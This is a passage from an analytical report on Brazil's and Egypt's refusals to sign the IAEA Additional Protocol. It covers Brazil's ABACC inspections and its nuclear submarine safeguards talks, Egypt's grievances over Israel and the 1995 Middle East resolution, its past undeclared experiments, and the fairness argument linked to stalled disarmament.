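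Brazil has issued new editions of the strategy since 2008. The 2012 edition apparently kept the condition with small changes, but it is less certain whether later editions repeat it. Brazil's latest papers for the NPT conferences do little to settle this, because they defend the refusal on other grounds and do not cite the strategy. The refusal has continued under several presidents, including Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022), who had little interest in disarmament.

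### What ABACC covers

Brazil's other main argument is that it is already under unusually close inspection. In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina, traditional rivals, agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors into the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects the same material under the Quadripartite Agreement.

In 2015 Brazil counted 25 nuclear facilities, all under both sets of safeguards, and about 60 inspections a year. The facilities included an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant on military sites. Brazil's working paper for the August 2022 Review Conference describes the navy's facilities as the only military ones in the world under IAEA safeguards, and Brazil and Argentina as among the most inspected countries. Many states that have signed the protocol have little to inspect, and few could match Brazil's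 record of inspections.

The arrangement has also built trust between the two neighbours, which no protocol could have done by itself. In the 1980s neither could be sure what the other's military was building. The governments first let each other's officials visit sensitive plants, and the inspectorate grew out of those visits. Duarte warns that other pairs of countries could not easily copy it, because it depended on a particular relationship.

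But ABACC and the IAEA both start from what Brazil has declared. A second inspectorate makes it less likely that a false entry in the accounts of a known plant will be missed. It helps much less in detecting an undeclared plant, since ABACC's inspectors have no routine right to look for one either. ABACC and the IAEA agree on what the Additional Protocol is for. *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026), a technical summary on ABACC's website, gives its purpose as allowing the IAEA to reach a conclusion on the absence of undeclared material and activities.

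The gap matters in practice because Brazil makes its own centrifuges. The navy builds them in the state of São Paulo, and the largest plant that uses them is at Resende, in the next state. This resembles the example of the workshop 200 km from the enrichment plant, and Brazil is not required to report how many rotors it has made. Nobody has produced evidence that Brazil is hiding centrifuges, but the IAEA has no routine way to check.

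The ABACC argument is also somewhat at odds with the 2008 condition. If double inspection already provides enough assurance, disarmament by the United States and Russia would give Brazil no new reason to sign the protocol. The two positions can be reconciled if Brazil considers the protocol technically unnecessary but would accept it as part of a fairer bargain. Its official papers generally make both arguments and do not say which would hold without the other.

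### The submarine

Brazil has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979 for its speed over long distances. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, told BBC News Brasil that a diesel-electric boat might take fifteen days to travel from the south of the country to a threat off the north, while a nuclear one might take three or four. The interview appears in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Brazil's 2022 paper also gives an economic reason: close to 85 per cent of the country's oil comes from offshore fields, and 95 per cent of its foreign trade travels by sea.

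The project gained momentum in 2008, the year of the defence strategy, when Brazil signed contracts with France for a shipyard, four conventional submarines and help with the nuclear one. Brazil is designing the reactor itself rather than getting it from France. The submarines have cost about 40 billion reais since 2008. At Iperó, in São Paulo state, technicians are still assembling a land-based prototype of the reactor, which Rabello hopes to have running within five years. In March 2026 he gave 2037 as the nuclear submarine's launch date. By September the date had slipped to 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy said it needed another US$194 million a year (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

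The NPT allows Brazil to build a nuclear-powered submarine. The boat will carry conventional torpedoes, and Brazil says its reactor will use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The 1991 agreement with Argentina expressly treats naval propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy, the only kind Brazil's constitution permits.

#### How Article 13 is meant to work

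The IAEA has to account for uranium inside a sealed reactor in a vessel designed to be hard to find. The people who negotiated safeguards agreements foresaw this problem, and paragraph 14 of the standard agreement lets a state take material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not prohibit. Brazil's equivalent is Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, which provides for "special procedures" while the material is in use for propulsion. Brazil has to agree these procedures with the IAEA before it fuels the reactor. Ordinary safeguards apply again when the fuel comes out, and until then ABACC is to keep a record of the material's total quantity and composition. Brazil says that it will keep the spent fuel in a pool and then in dry storage, and that it has no plans to reprocess it.

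A hypothetical case shows where the negotiators have to be careful. Suppose that a submarine's core holds 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 6 per cent. That is 120 kg of uranium-235, well above the significant quantity of 75 kg. Inspectors can measure the fuel before it goes into the boat, but if they examine it too closely they learn how the navy has designed it. Years later they can measure it again when it comes out. By then the reactor has burned some of the uranium-235, perhaps 40 kg of it:

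120 kg loaded − 40 kg burned = 80 kg expected in the spent fuel

To judge whether the 40 kg figure is right, inspectors would want to know how hard and how long the reactor had run. That would reveal something about where the submarine had been and how fast it had travelled, which navies don't like to disclose. If inspectors had to rely on the navy's own figure, their verification would be weaker. Seals on the reactor compartment and checks in port could reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

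#### Where the talks stand

Brazil invoked Article 13 in a letter to the IAEA dated 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023), and submitted its first proposal in May 2022. Talks have continued since, and senior officials of both inspectorates have visited the facilities. When Brazil and the IAEA secretariat agree on a text, it will go to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action". Australia strongly supported this arrangement in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. Australia has its own interest in the matter, since it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help and needs a similar arrangement.

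The talks had no deadline in March 2026. They were still going on in late 2026, and no country had concluded an agreement of this kind, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. South Korea has now begun talks too. An InDepthNews article argues that whatever Brazil and Australia obtain will set a precedent for later applicants, so the IAEA has reason to be slow. Brazil is in no great hurry either, since the launch is twelve years off, but it will need an arrangement earlier for the prototype at Iperó.

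Some IAEA officials see the Additional Protocol as a way to make these negotiations easier. Diverted submarine fuel would be of little use for a weapon without a secret plant to enrich it further or extract plutonium from it. If inspectors were confident that Brazil had no such plant, they could accept knowing less about the reactor. South Korea and Australia both have protocols and the broader conclusion, so of the three countries now in talks, only Brazil is asking the IAEA to accept less visibility at sea without offering more on land. Brazil responded in its 2022 paper with the legal argument that Article 13 does not make special procedures depend on a protocol, and that using the article creates no duty to sign one. That reading of the agreement seems correct, but it does not explain how the IAEA could get the same assurance by other means.

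### The statement of May 2026

Brazil restated its full position at the 2026 Review Conference. In Brazil's statement of 5 May to the committee on non-proliferation, its delegate began by saying that non-proliferation "cannot be meaningfully pursued in isolation" from the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament obligations. He said that comprehensive agreements remain the standard that Article III requires, and that Additional Protocols are voluntary and sovereign instruments that nobody may make a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. He added that efforts to strengthen safeguards should take account of arrangements that already work, such as ABACC, which was then approaching its thirty-fifth anniversary.

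Abdenur had made many of the same points in 2004, and had used the phrase "one-size-fits-all", which the delegate now applied to naval propulsion. In 2015, Brazil had said it would accept new safeguards only after the nuclear powers had advanced towards disarmament. In 2026 it did not repeat that condition, but said more generally that non-proliferation obligations will last only if a genuine commitment to disarmament supports them. The speech was short and may not reflect a change of policy, but its wording would leave a future government free to sign the Protocol, or to go on refusing even after a new disarmament treaty.

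The delegate cited the final document of the 2010 Review Conference to support the claim that the protocol is voluntary. That document does treat the decision as a sovereign one, but it also includes an action point encouraging every state without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible. Brazil had joined the consensus on both passages, and it reproduced the action point in its *National implementation of the action plan of the 2010 Review Conference* (2015).

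He added a newer complaint about armed attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. He named no country, but Israel and the United States had bombed such facilities in Iran in June 2025. He argued that treating inspected plants as legitimate targets would gravely weaken the logic of verification. He did not connect this to the protocol, but a state that gives inspectors a fuller list of its nuclear sites may worry that a potential attacker could obtain it.

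### Disagreement inside Brazil

The diplomats have usually avoided ruling out signature. Abdenur called the protocol good, and since then the foreign ministry has favoured the words "voluntary" and "sovereign", which make the decision Brazil's but leave open what it should be. This is partly professional habit, since diplomats have to deal with the governments that want Brazil to sign. In 2011 they persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to accept ABACC for the time being in place of a protocol, which removed some of the pressure to sign.

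The navy is blunter. Admiral Rabello, asked about the protocol in March 2026, said he was against it and that Brazil could not negotiate away or accept anything that compromised its defence. He has more at stake than the diplomats, because the navy developed the centrifuges and is building the submarine, and a protocol would bring inspectors closer to both. Presidents have tended to support the navy, at least in words. Lula, president again since 2023, visited the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó in August 2026 and said that a country of Brazil's size could not keep its head bowed all its life. His government had cut 4.4 billion reais from the defence budget three months earlier, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, which cites the Brazilian daily *Folha de S.Paulo*.

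Some of those involved value autonomy for its own sake. *Australia and Brazil in the nuclear hierarchical order* (Guimarães, 2025), a doctoral thesis on both countries' nuclear policies from 1945 to 2024, finds the pursuit of technological independence in Brazil's submarine programme, its co-operation with Argentina and its criticism of the non-proliferation rules. On this account, the refusal is part of a pursuit much older than the protocol, and a cut in Russian or American warheads would probably not be enough to end the refusal.

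Brazil's nuclear industry has reasons both to support and to oppose signing the protocol. It is a state monopoly, and the company that runs Resende depends on the navy for its centrifuges, so it would struggle to campaign against the navy's secrecy. But the industry also hopes to export enriched uranium, and Brazil has the world's sixth-largest uranium reserves, with much of its territory still unexplored. Foreign customers and partners would probably find it easier to deal with Brazil if it signed.

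Brazilians who favour signing have been a minority. The best known is the physicist José Goldemberg, who was in charge of science policy under Collor when the government shut down the military's work on explosives. He argued that Brazil had nothing to hide and that refusing only encouraged others to suspect that it did. Some foreign supporters of disarmament agree that Brazil should sign. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Brazil* recommends that the country conclude a protocol and ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which has been before the Brazilian Congress since 2018. It does not suggest that Brazil should wait for the nuclear powers before concluding a protocol.

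At the other extreme, a few politicians want the bomb itself. Renan Santos, a candidate in the 2026 presidential election, said in August that Brazil would have to discuss having nuclear weapons if it wanted to sit at the table with the United States, India, Russia and China, although he doubted that it could build any within ten years. He was the only candidate to make such a proposal explicitly, according to Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026). The newspaper quotes the historian Carlo Patti, who thinks that Brazil has no bomb because it has never faced a threat that would justify one.

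A president who sided with Goldemberg could drop the 2008 condition with a new decree. Bringing a protocol into force would take longer, because the constitution requires Congress to approve treaties that impose serious commitments on the country, and when it last approved a treaty on this subject, it attached an understanding about disarmament.

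## Egypt's refusal

Egypt shares Brazil's complaint that the five nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm, but its main grievance is against Israel, which never joined the NPT and so made no promises under it. Egypt's case therefore depends on other states' promises about Israel, above all in a 1995 resolution.

This also makes Egypt harder to satisfy. The United States and Russia could partly meet Brazil's demands by cutting their arsenals, but only Israel can decide to join the treaty or open its reactor at Dimona to inspectors.

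### The zone proposal and ratification

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but delayed ratifying it, largely because Israel had not signed. In 1974 Egypt and Iran, then under the Shah, asked the UN General Assembly to support a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. In such a zone, the countries of a region agree by treaty not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. Egypt preferred this to the NPT alone because a zone would put Israel under the same rules as its neighbours.

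According to Egypt, the General Assembly endorsed the idea of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East every year from 1980 without a vote. Israel accepted this but maintained that the states of the region had to negotiate the zone directly with one another.

Egypt finally ratified the NPT in February 1981, two years after making peace with Israel and at a time when it hoped to buy power reactors abroad. It took on all the duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state, though Israel took no matching step. That June, Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. The UN Security Council called on Israel to urgently place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but Israel has never placed its Dimona reactor under safeguards.

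### The resolution of 1995

Egypt had a second chance to bargain when the parties had to decide how long to extend the treaty. Two months before the conference, Egypt was suggesting that it would not support an indefinite extension unless Israel joined, according to *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (1995) by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The United States wanted an indefinite extension, and Israel had no intention of joining. The institute thought the dispute might cause a crisis between Washington and Cairo, and considered a fixed extension of perhaps 25 years as a possible compromise.

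The parties to the NPT extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a resolution on the Middle East alongside the extension. The resolution called on every state in the region that had not joined the NPT to do so as soon as possible, "without exception", and to accept full safeguards. It also called on the region's governments to take practical steps towards a verifiable zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on all NPT parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to do their utmost to help. It did not name Israel or set a deadline.

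Egypt cared less about the resolution's wording than about its sponsors, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, which are the treaty's three depositary governments. Nabil Fahmy, Egypt's ambassador in Washington from 1999 to 2008, stressed their role in Pomper and Crail's *Interview With Nabil Fahmy, Egyptian Ambassador to the United States* and called the resolution a "political statement". In return for a political commitment that nobody could enforce, Egypt had consented to a permanent legal treaty and could not easily withdraw that consent.

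Egypt regards the resolution as part of the bargain that extended the NPT, and it has good support for that view. In 2010 the treaty's parties, including the United States, agreed by consensus that the resolution was an essential element of the 1995 outcome and part of the basis on which they had extended the treaty without a vote. But the extension decision contains no condition about the Middle East, so failure to create a zone does not undo the extension.

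### Why Egypt considers the promise broken

The sponsors did very little for fifteen years. Fahmy complained in 2008 that NPT members had adopted only one resolution on the region, had done nothing to carry it out, and had co-operated more on nuclear matters with non-parties in the region than with members.

The 2010 Review Conference produced a more definite plan, under which the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors were to convene a conference of all Middle Eastern states in 2012 and appoint a facilitator to prepare it. They took almost seventeen months to name the facilitator and a host country. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place that year, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement among the region's states on terms for the meeting. Egypt maintains that all but one of these states had committed to attend, that the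 conveners consulted none of them about the postponement, and that the postponement breached the conveners' obligations. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a new deadline for the meeting, and that year's Review Conference ended without an agreed document.

Egypt's accusation is strongest for 2012, because the conveners had a specific task and a deadline, which they missed. It is weaker for 1995, when the sponsors promised only to make an effort and had no power to secure Israel's consent. Fahmy himself accepted that the region's states would have to negotiate a zone and that nobody could impose one.

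Israel wants peace and reliable security arrangements in the region before it discusses nuclear disarmament, and it can point out that Iraq, Iran and Syria all pursued secret nuclear work as members of the NPT. Egypt thinks that if the most dangerous weapons are left until last, negotiators will never get to them. The two countries argued about this order in the regional arms-control talks that followed the 1991 Madrid peace conference, and those talks collapsed in 1995.

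### The UN conferences since 2019

In 2018 the Arab states turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold a conference by the end of 2019 and a week-long session every year after that, until the participants complete a binding treaty on a zone (decision reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The same year, the United States and Israel voted against the Assembly's annual resolution on the zone, ending 38 years of consensus.

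The conference's 24 members are the 22 Arab League states, Iran and Israel. The first session, in November 2019, issued a political declaration inviting every state in the region to take part. The second adopted rules of procedure and set up a committee to work between sessions. Under rule 21 the members decide everything by consensus, so Israel could block any outcome if it attended. Egypt presents this as a reassurance to Israel, though the other 23 members also have a veto.

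Israel has not attended the conference. At the sixth session, in November 2025, Israel and Comoros were the only members absent, according to UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states attended as observers, but the United States did not. Delegates discussed how members of a zone might settle disputes and what guarantees they might get against nuclear attack. The seventh session opened on 16 November 2026 under Oman's presidency, and its president again appealed to the absent states to join, according to Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster linked to Hezbollah.

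These meetings have kept the subject under discussion and covered some useful details, but Egypt itself still says negotiations on the zone have yet to begin. A treaty without Israel would add little, because the other members of the conference have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

Egypt also pursues the matter at the IAEA. According to the IAEA, its General Conference asked in 1991 for a model safeguards agreement for a future zone, and in 2025 the director general was still looking for enough common ground to write one. Every year Egypt proposes a resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East. The resolution won 120 votes in September 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt's resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025), and 112 a year later, with none against, according to El Balad.

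### Ramzy's speech of December 2007

Egypt publicly refused the Additional Protocol on Tuesday 11 December 2007, in a speech by the foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, that his deputy, Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy, delivered to the Egyptian Council on Foreign Affairs. The date follows from two sources. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections* places the speech on a Tuesday and the newspaper coverage on the Wednesday. NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Chronology* (2011) cites a story with nearly the same headline in the *International Herald Tribune* of 12 December 2007, which was a Wednesday.

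Ramzy said that Egypt would not sign the protocol because it was voluntary. He added that Egypt would accept no additional commitment while Israel chose "to stay outside international legitimacy" (The Jerusalem Post, *Egypt won't sign UN nuclear watchdog protocols*).

The speech also had a more practical purpose. In late October, Egypt had announced plans to build several nuclear power stations, and it needed foreign suppliers. According to NTI, the United States, Canada and France were making their help conditional on the protocol. A Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, based on the text the ministry distributed, focuses on this dispute. Aboul Gheit objected to suppliers demanding more than the treaties required, and warned that such demands could leave developing countries permanently dependent on developed ones. He also insisted on the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for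 peaceful purposes.

According to NTI, Egypt rejected an invitation in February 2008 to join the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American programme for sharing nuclear technology, because joining would have required it to sign the protocol. That July, however, Fahmy said that Egypt had not rejected the partnership but had not yet agreed to join, and that the scheme did too little about states outside the NPT.

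In the same interview, Fahmy came close to stating a condition. He said that states that kept their promises might do more, "provided you get others who are outside the treaty to do more". He did not insist that Israel disarm first. As early steps, he suggested that states put unsafeguarded facilities under inspection, close them, or limit enrichment and reprocessing. He did not say whether any of these steps would be enough for Egypt to sign the protocol, so Egypt's conditions, like Brazil's, are unclear.

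An Israeli signature on an additional protocol might not be enough either. Israel could sign a limited version, as India did, and keep inspectors away from Dimona. Egypt would then face much heavier duties under an agreement of the same name.

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the American think tank the Stimson Center, wrote in 2010 that Egypt had a "legitimate beef" about the 1995 resolution, though he suspected that Egypt focused on Israel partly to avoid the subject of Iran.

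### The statement of 4 May 2026

Egypt made its fullest recent case to the 2026 Review Conference's committee on non-proliferation, a day before Brazil spoke there. In its Arabic statement, Egypt argued that comprehensive safeguards agreements are the only legally binding verification requirement under Article III. It said that making the voluntary protocol compulsory would openly violate the treaty's text and upset the balance between rights and obligations. Its central objection was that such attempts place additional burdens on compliant states while states that have not joined the treaty bear no similar obligations.

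The Arabic word for "compliant", *multazima*, can also mean "committed", so the sentence may refer either to states that have honoured their obligations or to states that have taken them on. Either way, the comparison is with states outside the treaty.

Egypt argues against making the protocol compulsory, but that does not explain why it should not sign voluntarily. It asked the conference to reaffirm that signing is each state's sovereign decision, and did not say under what conditions it would sign. The claim about the treaty's text is also debatable, because the NPT does not forbid its parties to agree on stronger safeguards.

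Egypt's complaint in the statement goes beyond the protocol. Egypt wants any new inspection method to have an agreed legal basis, and it objects to the IAEA evaluating states with sources of information that the law does not provide for. This could restrict work the IAEA already does without a protocol, such as comparing a state's reports with outside information. Egypt also criticises exemptions that allow nuclear trade with non-parties. It rejects the idea of "proliferation for friendly states" and the division of nuclear-armed countries into responsible and irresponsible ones.

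Egypt is more cautious than Brazil about naval propulsion. It warns that reactors that move pose difficult problems for safeguards, and says inspectors must be able to verify the nuclear material without interruption. The two governments agree about attacks on nuclear facilities, which Egypt says undermine the credibility of safeguards.

Egypt asked the conference to renew its call for Israel to join immediately and unconditionally as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Four days later, the Egyptian Foreign Ministry said the 1995 resolution remained in force as a central part of the deal that had allowed the extension, according to El Balad.

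### Unreported experiments

Egypt's description of itself as a compliant state has a weak point. In 2004 the IAEA followed up published information about nuclear work that Egypt had not declared, and in February 2005 it reported what it had found to its Board. Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, lists the main items. He had earlier been head of the IAEA's safeguards department. Egypt had failed to declare:

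- 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making uranium metal and the gas that centrifuges enrich
- 3 kg of uranium metal and 9.5 kg of imported thorium compounds
- fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent, some of which scientists had used in experiments on dissolving fuel
- the irradiation of uranium and thorium samples, which scientists then dissolved in three laboratories

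The experiments deserved attention because irradiating uranium produces plutonium, and dissolving the irradiated uranium is the first chemical step towards separating that plutonium. Irradiated thorium yields uranium-233, which can also be used in a bomb. But the quantities were small. The tetrafluoride contained about 51 kg of uranium, and the metal brought the total to 54 kg. If all of it was natural uranium, that is about 0.5% of the 10 tonnes that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

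Egypt said it and the IAEA had "differing interpretations" of Egypt's reporting duties, according to Krepon. The IAEA called the reporting failures a matter of concern. It concluded that the research, some of it four decades old, was not aimed at weapons and did not include enrichment, according to Daily News Egypt.

The Atomic Energy Authority, which keeps Egypt's nuclear accounts, told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material in the country. After October 2006 it searched the whole country and found further unreported items, several made of depleted uranium. In its safeguards report for 2008, the IAEA said the issues it had raised in 2005 were "no longer outstanding". Goldschmidt complained that the report did not explain how Egypt had resolved them.

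The IAEA never formally declared Egypt to be in non-compliance, a finding that would have sent the case to the UN Security Council. Goldschmidt asked why in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009). He saw no grounds to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations, and mainly criticized the IAEA for giving its Board too little information, too late.

### The uranium particles at Inshas

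The same report for 2008 disclosed that inspectors' swabs in 2007 and 2008 had picked up particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at Inshas, the site north-east of Cairo where Egypt has its two research reactors. Egypt said the particles might have come from abroad with contaminated containers for radioisotopes, which hospitals and farm researchers use.

Press reports differed on how alarming the particles were. Two diplomats put the enrichment above 20 per cent but below the level needed for weapons, according to The Irish Times' *UN agency looks at Egyptian uranium traces*. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt refusing to sign WMD treaties* called the uranium weapons-grade. Older research reactors in many countries use fuel enriched to between 35 and 90 per cent, so such particles can have an innocent source. Hussein's *Uranium traces discovered in Egypt not unusual, says diplomat*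 cites a diplomat close to the IAEA as saying that inspectors quite often find traces at nuclear sites.

The head of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority said in May 2009 that the IAEA had accepted the explanation about the containers, but the IAEA reported that it had not yet identified the source. The inquiry was still open in November 2010, according to Egypt Independent's *IAEA probes enriched uranium found in Egypt, says report*. The article quotes what officials described as a confidential Egyptian paper, which included concerns about comparisons with Iran and Syria and the question of whether it had been a mistake not to report the activity at the start. Egypt's ambassador to the IAEA doubted that the paper was genuine.

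The matter then seems to have faded without a published explanation of the particles. The IAEA's favourable yearly findings for Egypt cover only declared material, so they do not show where the particles came from.

With a protocol in force, inspectors could have looked for the source in any building at Inshas and asked to take samples elsewhere, such as where the isotope containers had been. In 2004, as it prepared to adopt the protocol, South Korea admitted to undeclared experiments of its own. Goldschmidt thought Egypt could best reassure others by applying the protocol, even without signing it.

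### The reactors at El Dabaa

The power programme behind the 2007 dispute has led to one large plant, at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast west of Alexandria. President Hosni Mubarak chose the site in August 2010. Russia did not insist on the protocol, and its state company, Rosatom, is building four 1,200-megawatt reactors there. Work on the first began in July 2022.

El Dabaa needs no new safeguards agreement because Egypt's existing one covers it. Egypt's 2010 nuclear law also restricts every nuclear facility to peaceful purposes and establishes an independent regulator, as Egypt told the Nuclear Security Summit in its *National Progress Report*.

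Plants of this type are among the easiest to inspect. The fuel arrives in large, individually numbered metal assemblies, so inspectors can count them instead of weighing powder or gas. The reactor stays closed between refuellings, and inspectors can seal it. When the operator opens it, inspectors can follow the used assemblies, in person and on camera, into a cooling pool, where they remain for years.

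The used fuel will contain a good deal of plutonium, perhaps 250 kg for each reactor in a year of full operation. Four reactors would therefore produce about a tonne:

4 reactors × 250 kg = 1,000 kg a year, or 125 significant quantities of 8 kg

This plutonium cannot be used in a weapon until someone extracts it in a reprocessing plant, and nobody has produced evidence that Egypt has or is planning one. Inspectors at El Dabaa should notice if fuel goes missing, but without the Additional Protocol they have no routine right to look for such a plant.

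Egypt will not renounce uranium enrichment in advance. Fahmy said in 2008 that Egypt would not even discuss its right to enrich, although it might decide that enrichment was unnecessary if its fuel supplies were secure. The United Arab Emirates, which also has four large reactors, gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its nuclear agreement with the United States and has an Additional Protocol in force.

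### The other treaties Egypt has not joined

The Additional Protocol is one of several agreements that Egypt supports to some degree but has not accepted. The table shows Egypt's position, taken from Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt*, alongside Israel's for comparison.

| Agreement | Egypt | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, not ratified | Not signed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Not signed | Signed 1993, not ratified |
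| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| African nuclear-weapon-free zone (Treaty of Pelindaba) | Signed 1996, not ratified | Outside the region |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Voted for the text in 2017, not signed | Not signed |

Egypt has openly linked several of these decisions to Israel. In August 2005 Aboul Gheit declined a request to ratify the test-ban treaty and said that Israel should first join the NPT, according to Arab News' *Egypt Sets Terms for Signing CTBT* (2005). The headline of CBS News' report on the same decision, *Egypt To Continue Nuclear Testing*, is misleading because Egypt has never tested a nuclear weapon. Egypt's refusal helped keep the treaty from entering into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states, including Egypt and Israel.

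Fahmy gave the same reason for staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. He said Egypt had no commitment to chemical weapons but did have "a commitment to equal standards for all in the Middle East", and would quickly reconsider if Israel took steps on the NPT or the zone. Many Arab governments had once made the same link, but by 2008 seventeen of the Arab League's 22 members had joined the convention, and Egypt is now the only one outside it. Israel has signed the convention, so Egypt has formally accepted less than Israel has on chemical weapons.

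This record makes it unlikely that Egypt's main objection is to the protocol's specific demands, such as visits at 24 hours' notice. The chemical and biological conventions impose quite different duties, and the biological one has no inspectors. Egypt has also reported its conventional arms to a UN register only once, in 1992. Fahmy said this was because other governments kept asking Egypt to be open about conventional weapons without asking the same of states with weapons of mass destruction.

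## Whether the unequal-burden argument holds

Brazil and Egypt make their case in speeches and working papers, and neither has set out every step of it. A version that fits both governments runs as follows:

1. The NPT is a bargain. The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, and in return the nuclear-weapon states promised to work towards disarmament.
2. Brazil and Egypt have kept their side of the bargain.
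3. The nuclear-weapon states have not kept theirs, and Israel, outside the treaty, has never taken on a comparable duty.
4. The Additional Protocol would be a new burden, and it would fall almost entirely on non-nuclear-weapon states.
5. A state that has kept a bargain does not have to take on new burdens under it while others are in default or exempt.
6. Brazil and Egypt therefore do not have to accept the protocol until that changes.

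Premise 2 is weaker for Egypt than for Brazil because of Egypt's unreported experiments. It is also slightly circular for both countries, because one of their promises is to hide no nuclear material, and the IAEA cannot fully check that promise without the protocol. Premise 4 depends on the disputable assumption that the protocol creates a new duty rather than just enforcing an old one. But most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 5.

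Premise 5 can be read as a legal claim that new duties need new consent. This is true, but it would hold even if the nuclear powers had scrapped every warhead, so it makes premise 3 irrelevant. It also shows only that Brazil and Egypt are free to refuse, not that they have a good reason to.

The fairness version does supply a reason, which is that states in default may not ask more of states that comply. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that international rules can treat states unequally as long as the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is the promise that the inequality will end through disarmament. If the nuclear powers no longer mean to disarm, the treaty preserves their advantage, and every new inspection duty adds to it. Tannenwald rejects the view that such complaints are a cynical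 cover for wanting the bomb, since states that are not seeking one regularly make them.

In the leverage version of the argument, states refuse the protocol because withholding something the nuclear-weapon states want may push those states to disarm. This is a prediction about how governments behave, so it could be wrong even if the complaint behind it is fair.

### Whether disarmament has stalled

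The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The total is more than 80 per cent below the mid-1980s peak of about 70,000, and it is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. About 9,745 warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, although part of that increase reflects better information about Russia. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads will probably soon enter the stockpiles faster than the two countries dismantle old ones.

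New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026) points out that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. The treaty's end also stopped the official declarations that showed outsiders how many strategic weapons each side had deployed.

The table compares what each of the five governments has been doing with how it explained itself at the 2026 Review Conference. The middle column comes from Kristensen and Korda, except for France's expansion, which comes from Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The last column draws on Kimball and on *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) by Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who sharply criticises all five.

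| State | Recent course | Its own account |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers; usable stockpile roughly stable | China's build-up is the problem, and Washington has proposed talks among several nuclear powers |
| Russia | Well advanced in replacing Soviet-era weapons; about 4,400 usable warheads | Washington passed up the chance to negotiate a successor to New START |
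| China | From about 600 warheads to 620 in a year, and still growing | It will never use nuclear weapons first, and the largest arsenals should shrink first |
| United Kingdom | Raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021 and stopped publishing its numbers | The main danger to the treaty is proliferation, and Russia threatens Europe |
| France | Has announced an expansion | The main danger is proliferation, and deterrence keeps the peace |

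Technical problems have slowed some of this work. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than planned, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. Neither government has presented these delays as disarmament.

Each of the five accounts has some merit. The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the world's warheads, about 10,500 to China's 620, so China has a case for letting them reduce their arsenals first. But China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either of them, and no country can negotiate by itself. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026) maintains that China has always stood for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, and blames the worsening climate on "a certain nuclear superpower".

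American officials used to cite the fall in warhead numbers since the Cold War as evidence that their country was complying with Article VI. Jeffrey Knopf, an American political scientist, doubts that this persuades anyone else. In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he writes that non-nuclear-weapon states pay less attention to numbers than to whether a government seems to intend to keep nuclear weapons permanently.

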